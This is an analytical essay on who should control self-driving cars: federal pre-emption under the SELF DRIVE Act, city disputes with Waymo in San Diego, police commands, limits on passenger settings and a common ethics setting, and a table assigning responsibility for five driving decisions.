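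The main bill in Congress is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026) would bar makers from selling a self-driving system without a safety case. The maker would write the safety case itself and give it to the regulator on request. The safety case would have to explain, among other things, how the system can comply with state and local traffic law.

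The disputed part is pre-emption, under which federal law displaces state and local law on the same subject. States and cities could not prohibit a maker from selling a system that has a safety case, or from introducing it into interstate commerce. They also could not require makers to send them crash reports, though state agencies would have access to a federal crash database. States and cities would keep their traffic laws, vehicle registration, insurance rules and congestion management, as well as powers over vehicle operation "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the automated driving system.

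That last phrase could cause years of litigation. The DMV's freeway order responded to how Waymo's system performed around construction closures and police cars, so the list of protected powers wouldn't clearly cover it. But keeping cars off freeways arguably doesn't stop anyone from selling them or introducing them into commerce, so the order might survive. Congress could settle the question by adding to the list the power to restrict a fleet that repeatedly breaks traffic law.

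Supporters of the bill want one set of rules, and Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* quotes Tesla and Honda praising the bill for this reason. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, expressed "grave concerns about the broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority". A car shouldn't need a different braking system in every state, but a federal standard that rests on the maker's own safety case is a poor substitute for a state agency that can act within days.

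A panel of the House Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026. Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, had withdrawn her support and voted no, though she told the panel she expected a bipartisan law eventually, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). In August, PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the bill as in committee. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) reports that lawmakers are expected only to extend the existing highway law before then, so the SELF DRIVE Act will almost certainly have to be reintroduced.

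A separate framework for driverless trucks went further. The House transport committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May as part of a highway bill, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026), but the full House never voted on it. Under the bill, the maker of a Level 4 or 5 truck would take on a human driver's duties for the driving task. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* points out that the bill deliberately leaves liability to the courts. An injured person would still have to prove a case under the ordinary law on defects and negligence.

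### China's city permits

In China, national ministries set the technical standards and approve vehicle models, and cities decide which companies may test cars or carry passengers on their roads. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulations, if a fully driverless car is at fault in a crash, its owner or manager compensates the victim and can then claim from the maker if a defect caused the crash. Beijing has had its own regulations on self-driving cars since April 2025.

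This lets a city open one district at a time, and lets other cities learn from its mistakes before they copy it. But a city may have a financial interest in the companies it regulates. Beijing's government owns the carmaker BAIC, for example, so it has a reason to be generous with permits. The mandatory national standard that takes effect in 2027 should help, because cities won't be able to lower it.

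### San Diego's dispute with Waymo

The best argument for giving cities more power is that they have to live with the cars. San Diego spent most of 2026 trying to get that power. In January, the board of its Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxis, voted 12 to 1 to oppose Waymo's expansion without local oversight, according to KPBS's *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* (2026).

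MTS then filed a formal protest with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses companies to charge for rides. MTS argued that stalled cars could block trolley tracks and buses, that Waymo would harm the taxi industry, and that local governments should have a say.

The commission's staff approved the expansion on 14 August without ruling on whether any of this was true. Huneycutt (2026) explains in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* that they could consider only whether Waymo's plan for passenger safety met the existing requirements. The DMV was responsible for safety on the road, and it had approved the larger operating domain in November 2025, before the MTS board voted. Local control and competition with taxis belonged in a separate rulemaking. Each step may have followed the rules, but the commission's procedure did not allow staff to consider MTS's question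 about trolley tracks. On 16 November 2026, a Waymo car backed through the crossing gates at a trolley station in Little Italy, as KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reports.

Waymo opened its service in September, and on 14 September the San Diego City Council passed a resolution asking the state to restore local control. The resolution also asked robotaxi companies to obey noise laws, reduce empty driving, and keep charging hubs away from homes and schools (KPBS, *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Adam Lane, a policy manager at Waymo, told the council that the resolution was premature and that the company had already trained nearly 300 local first responders (KPBS, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026).

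Some effects on the city have nothing to do with crashes. In the Los Angeles Times' *'They come in droves'* (2026), a resident describes waiting an hour to charge his car while Waymos filled the station. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, writes that Waymo drove 121 million miles in California over 18 months, nearly half of them without a passenger. Taxis with human drivers also travel empty between fares, so the figure needs a comparison, but it still means a lot of extra traffic. Hatlestad also objects that Waymo has redacted much of its reporting to the state, including how long its cars stay stopped and where they stop away from the kerb. A city needs that information to know whether the cars are blocking its bus lanes.

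The main objection to local control is that rules would differ from city to city. San Diego County has 18 cities, and a taxi crossing several of them in one trip can't sensibly follow a different driving policy in each. Waymo told the commission that the commission itself had already refused cities a veto for this reason. A veto would also hurt people who want the service. Paul Downey of a local seniors' foundation, quoted by Times of San Diego (2026), said that "blanket opposition" sent the wrong signal in a city whose older population is growing.

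MTS also has a conflict of interest, because it regulates taxis and one of its three arguments was that taxis would lose business. Protecting drivers' jobs is a legitimate political aim, but a city that pursues it through safety permits will struggle to convince people that its safety decisions are honest.

The fragmentation argument is weak against local rules about places but persuasive against local rules about behaviour. A rule about a place, such as "don't stop on this block between 7 and 9 a.m.", adds one entry to the car's map. A rule about behaviour, such as a longer following distance, may require the maker to change and retest the planner. If each of 18 cities changed one setting, the maker would have to test up to 18 versions. Cities should therefore control places: stopping zones, bus lanes, track crossings, closures for events and the location of charging sites. They should also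 get the stoppage data and be able to charge for empty miles. They shouldn't set following distances or decide which software is fit to drive.

Cities without these powers tend to use whatever other means they have. After noise complaints, Santa Monica's council ordered a Waymo charging site to close between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., and the dispute went to court (Ferris, 2026, *Lawsuits fly in dispute over Waymo's Santa Monica charging station*). San Diego's council has asked the independent airport authority to ban the cars from the airport. In Mass Transit's *CA: Should the San Diego airport ban robotaxis?*, several economists rejected a ban, and James Hamilton of UC San Diego suggested separate pick-up stations and a higher fee instead. These measures would deal with congestion at the kerb and still let passengers choose the cars.

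### Makers, legislatures and regulators

A self-driving system's maker knows more about it than anyone else. Waymo's engineers worked out why their cars were driving past school buses and wrote the correction before any regulator had described the fault. A maker can also change a whole fleet within weeks. The safety case in the SELF DRIVE Act relies on the maker's knowledge, because it has the maker collect the evidence and draw the conclusion.

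Makers profit from bold driving. If more assertive driving saves one minute on each of Waymo's half a million weekly rides, the company gains about 8,300 hours of car time a week, as much as 50 extra cars would supply if they drove around the clock. Pedestrians and cyclists bear most of any added risk. Makers have a strong reason to prevent disasters, because a bad crash can ruin a company, as happened to Cruise, but they have much less reason to avoid making a pedestrian step back onto the kerb.

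Legislatures are accountable to pedestrians as well as passengers. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue on democratic grounds that the public must decide whom self-driving cars save in a crash. The same argument applies to everyday driving, because pedestrians can vote even though they haven't agreed to Waymo's terms of service.

Legislatures are slow, though, and they write in general terms. Britain passed its Act in 2024 and won't implement all of it until 2027, and the American bill has stalled. By the time a legislature had agreed on how a car should respond to a row of cones, the software would have changed several times. Legislatures should therefore decide matters that don't change with each software release. They can specify who is responsible for the driving, ban weighing people's lives by age or sex, and write exceptions for ordinary situations such as a blocked lane.

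Regulators can work in more detail. A specialist agency can study braking data, compare companies, and revise a numerical limit without a new act of parliament. Raviv's claim that the American agency already has the authority it needs is attractive because, if correct, the agency wouldn't have to wait for Congress.

The agency may still lack the facts, because it learns about near misses, interventions by remote staff and failed detections mostly from the companies it regulates. NHTSA's investigation into Tesla encountered gaps in the company's crash data. A regulator that sets a limit should therefore specify the data needed to check whether cars comply, and pay for some independent measurement, such as roadside cameras at a sample of junctions.

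### Police commands

Police officers and firefighters have the clearest claim to give orders on the spot, because a commander at a gas leak can't wait for a regulator or a company's engineers. In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation told developers that a vehicle which "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public" (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California for new standards after stalled Waymos held up traffic on the Fourth of July (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*). He later backed a bill in Congress on the same problem (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

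An officer first has to know that a car is driving itself. NHTSA has proposed a standard for cyan marker lamps on self-driving vehicles and noted their value to police and first responders, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). The lamps would be optional, so an officer couldn't conclude from their absence that a person was driving. They should be compulsory for driverless fleets.

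Police and city governments could also abuse the power to command a car. An officer who could send a taxi to a police station with its passenger inside could detain someone without an arrest. A city could use an emergency zone to keep journalists away from a protest, or leave the zone in place for days after the emergency ended. The safest arrangement is to limit officials to a short list of commands: stop, move out of the way, leave this area, and keep out of it. No officer should be able to choose the passenger's destination or lock the doors. Each order should expire automatically and leave a record that a court can examine.

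The more cars an order can reach, the more security it needs. Someone in a fake police uniform can stop one taxi by holding up a hand, just as they could stop a human driver. Someone who steals the password for fleet messages could empty a district of taxis or send hundreds of cars onto the same road. The Bilirakis text would require safety cases to include plans against "false and malicious vehicle control commands". It would also be sensible to have a second official confirm any order covering more than a few blocks. California gives companies two minutes to instruct their fleets after such an order, so confirming it within that time would not delay the cars' departure.

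### What a passenger may choose

A passenger is the only person who agreed to the trip, so it seems reasonable to let them shape it. According to Huneycutt, a Waymo passenger can already adjust the drop-off point, sound the horn to find the car, and signal an urgent need for help through a screen.

Tesla gives owners much more influence over the driving. Its driver-assistance software has offered profiles called Chill, Standard and Hurry, among others, and in October 2025 Tesla added one called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often. An earlier set of profiles included rolling stops, a feature Tesla later recalled. A company that sells an aggressive driving mode encourages aggressive driving. The usual defence, that the human remains the legal driver and could drive the same way by hand, is therefore weak even for driver assistance, and it fails completely for a car with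 no human driver.

The time saved is also small. Waymo's average trip is about 3.9 miles, according to Hatlestad. At a steady 35 mph instead of 30, it would take 67 seconds less, and traffic lights would usually reduce that saving. Only the passenger benefits from the shorter trip, while everyone the car passes would face a heavier impact in a crash.

A useful test is whether changing a setting could increase the risk to anyone outside the car. Music and cabin temperature clearly pass, and so does gentler acceleration in most traffic. Other settings that look private fail it:

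- Someone who gets carsick might ask for soft braking. From 10 metres per second, a car braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, and at 4 it needs 12.5. The setting must not apply when a person is in the way.
- A passenger may want to get out right outside a shop, but opening the door there could injure a cyclist in the bike lane.
- A slower maximum speed is usually harmless in town, but it may provoke dangerous overtaking on a fast rural road.

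Passengers should be able to make the car more careful towards other people, but never less. For example, they could double the following distance but not halve it. Lercher and colleagues propose a similar rule for makers, who could add to a regulator's priorities but not reverse them.

### Personal and common ethics settings

Some philosophers and lawyers would even let passengers decide how the car weighs their lives against other people's when it can't avoid a crash. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a hypothetical dial for this, with settings that range from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. The maker would provide the dial and make sure that the car obeyed it, and the passenger would bear the burden of choosing the setting.

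Suppose a car can stay in its lane, with a 30 percent chance of killing a pedestrian, or swerve into a wall, with a 20 percent chance of killing its passenger. At the impartial setting it swerves. If the passenger's life counts *w* times as much as the pedestrian's, the car stays in its lane when

$$0.2\,w > 0.3, \quad \text{that is, when } w > 1.5$$

A fairly small turn of the dial towards egoism would therefore move the danger from the passenger to the pedestrian.

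The argument for the dial is that it leaves a personal decision to the person whose life is at stake. Many legal systems are lenient towards people who harm someone else to save themselves in an emergency, but a programmer who is in no danger can't claim that leniency. The dial also makes the choice visible, whereas a company's cost function is usually secret.

But a passenger who sets the dial before a trip is also choosing a policy at leisure, not reacting to an emergency, and the pedestrian who may die because of that choice has no say in it. An egoistic setting would also conflict with the German ethics commission's rule that people who create a risk must not sacrifice those who have no part in it.

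Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, argue that passengers themselves would do better under one compulsory setting. They expect personal settings to create a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice makes everyone worse off. Invented numbers for one person's risk of death show how this works:

| | Everyone else's car is impartial | Everyone else's car is selfish |
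|---|---|---|
| My car is impartial | 2 | 4 |
| My car is selfish | 1 | 3 |

A selfish setting lowers my risk by 1 whatever the others choose. Everyone reasons the same way and chooses it, so everyone faces a risk of 3 instead of 2. Only a rule that binds all cars can keep the risk at 2.

The conclusion depends on selfish cars causing more harm overall, and nobody has measured whether they would. If they only moved harm from one car's passengers to another's, passengers' risk would stay about the same. People on foot would still gain from a common setting, because they bear the risk of selfish cars and have no car to protect them.

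Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan raise another objection. Their survey participants disapproved of laws that would force cars to sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, and the researchers warned that such laws could delay the adoption of safer cars and so lead to more deaths. This is a serious problem for cars people buy, but less so for taxis, because few passengers will ask about crash settings before a short ride.

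A common setting is the better policy, and it is mainly useful in ordinary traffic, since crashes that offer a real choice of victim are rare. Choosing a following distance has the same structure as the table. Each impatient passenger would like their own car to follow closely and the car behind to leave a longer gap, so a common minimum protects all of them. Gogoll and Müller's argument establishes only that the setting should be common. A public authority should choose what it is.

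### Cars with no controls to take over

Passengers in some new cars, such as Tesla's Cybercab, can't take over because the cars have no steering wheel or pedals. The enthusiasts' site Tesla Mag counted 463 Cybercabs on the Texas register in late October (*Robotaxis sans volant*, 2026). In June the US government proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving, according to Popa's *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

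Passengers lose less than it seems when the pedals are removed. A person who hasn't been watching the road is a poor emergency driver, and many robotaxi passengers can't drive. A child or a drunk passenger could also do serious damage with a working brake pedal.

Passengers need a way to end the trip. Under the Bilirakis text, a car with no human controls must let an occupant command it to reach a minimal risk condition, and then let them get out safely. Letting the passenger decide whether to stop while the car selects the place is sensible as long as the car correctly identifies its surroundings. When a Waymo drove Elliot Slade and his fiancée through a freeway construction zone, a stop command might have left them parked among moving machinery, because the car may not have recognised the zone. The command should therefore also connect the passenger to a person who can view the scene, and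 warn police or road workers if the car has stopped somewhere dangerous.

### Five decisions

The table applies these arguments to five decisions. The operator is the company that runs the taxi service, and may also be the maker.

| Decision | Who sets the limit | Who may override it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Passenger chooses the destination; city and maker exclude streets | Police; operator, for safety | Operator |
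| Following distance | Regulator sets the minimum; maker sets the actual gap | Passenger, only to lengthen it | Maker |
| Crossing a solid line | Legislature writes the exceptions; maker turns them into rules | Police officer at the scene | Maker; operator if its staff gave a wrong answer |
| Exceeding the speed limit | Legislature | Nobody, except that the car may speed for the few seconds needed to avoid a crash | Maker |
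| Leaving an emergency zone | Emergency commander | Officer beside the car | Operator for delay; the public authority for a wrongful order |

If a city closes a street for a school run, a car taking a passenger home uses another route, and the operator is responsible if the car uses the closed street. San Diego's council would go further and let a city exclude the whole service. The economists who opposed the airport ban would probably object even to some closures. If a city closes a street only to robotaxis, it should have to publish its reasons, so that a court can judge whether the closure is meant to improve safety or to protect taxi drivers from competition.

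**Following distance.** The regulator sets the braking and response time that a maker may assume on a wet road, which determine the minimum gap. A maker with better brakes should be able to earn a shorter gap by proving them on a test track, because the regulator can check that claim. Contissa and colleagues' case for personal choice is weakest here, since the people in the car ahead would bear much of the risk.

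**Crossing a solid line.** The taxi behind the delivery van may pass if the legislature has written an exception for blocked lanes and the road is clear. Remote staff may tell the car that the van is empty, but they can't create an exception themselves. German law would allow the technical supervisor to approve the manoeuvre even without an exception. That is more flexible in unusual cases, such as a fallen tree that no exception covers, and a legislature that expects many such cases might reasonably prefer it. An officer at the scene can wave the car across under either system.

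**Exceeding the speed limit.** Neither the passenger nor the maker should decide whether a car cruises above the speed limit. Most of the motorists in the RAC's poll would disagree, and so presumably would the owners who choose Mad Max. If they are right that a limit is too low, they should ask the authority to raise it for everyone. The maker still has to write the emergency exception into the software and show it to the regulator. It should also have to report every use, because daily use would suggest that the exception isn't limited to emergencies.

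**Leaving an emergency zone.** The commander draws the zone and the car chooses its own route out. If an officer beside the car signals it to stay, that signal overrides the order to leave, because the officer may have noticed a hose or an injured person on the road. The car may refuse to move only if moving would hit someone. A passenger who lives inside the zone can ask to get out and walk, and the car should let them out at the first safe place. The police then decide whether they may go in. Makers would like protection from lawsuits when they obey an order, and they should have it if the order was genuine and the car carried it out safely. A judge can't approve each zone in advance during a fire, as people who distrust the police would want, but can review the record the next day and should be able to order the authority to compensate people if it used the power for anything other than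 an emergency.
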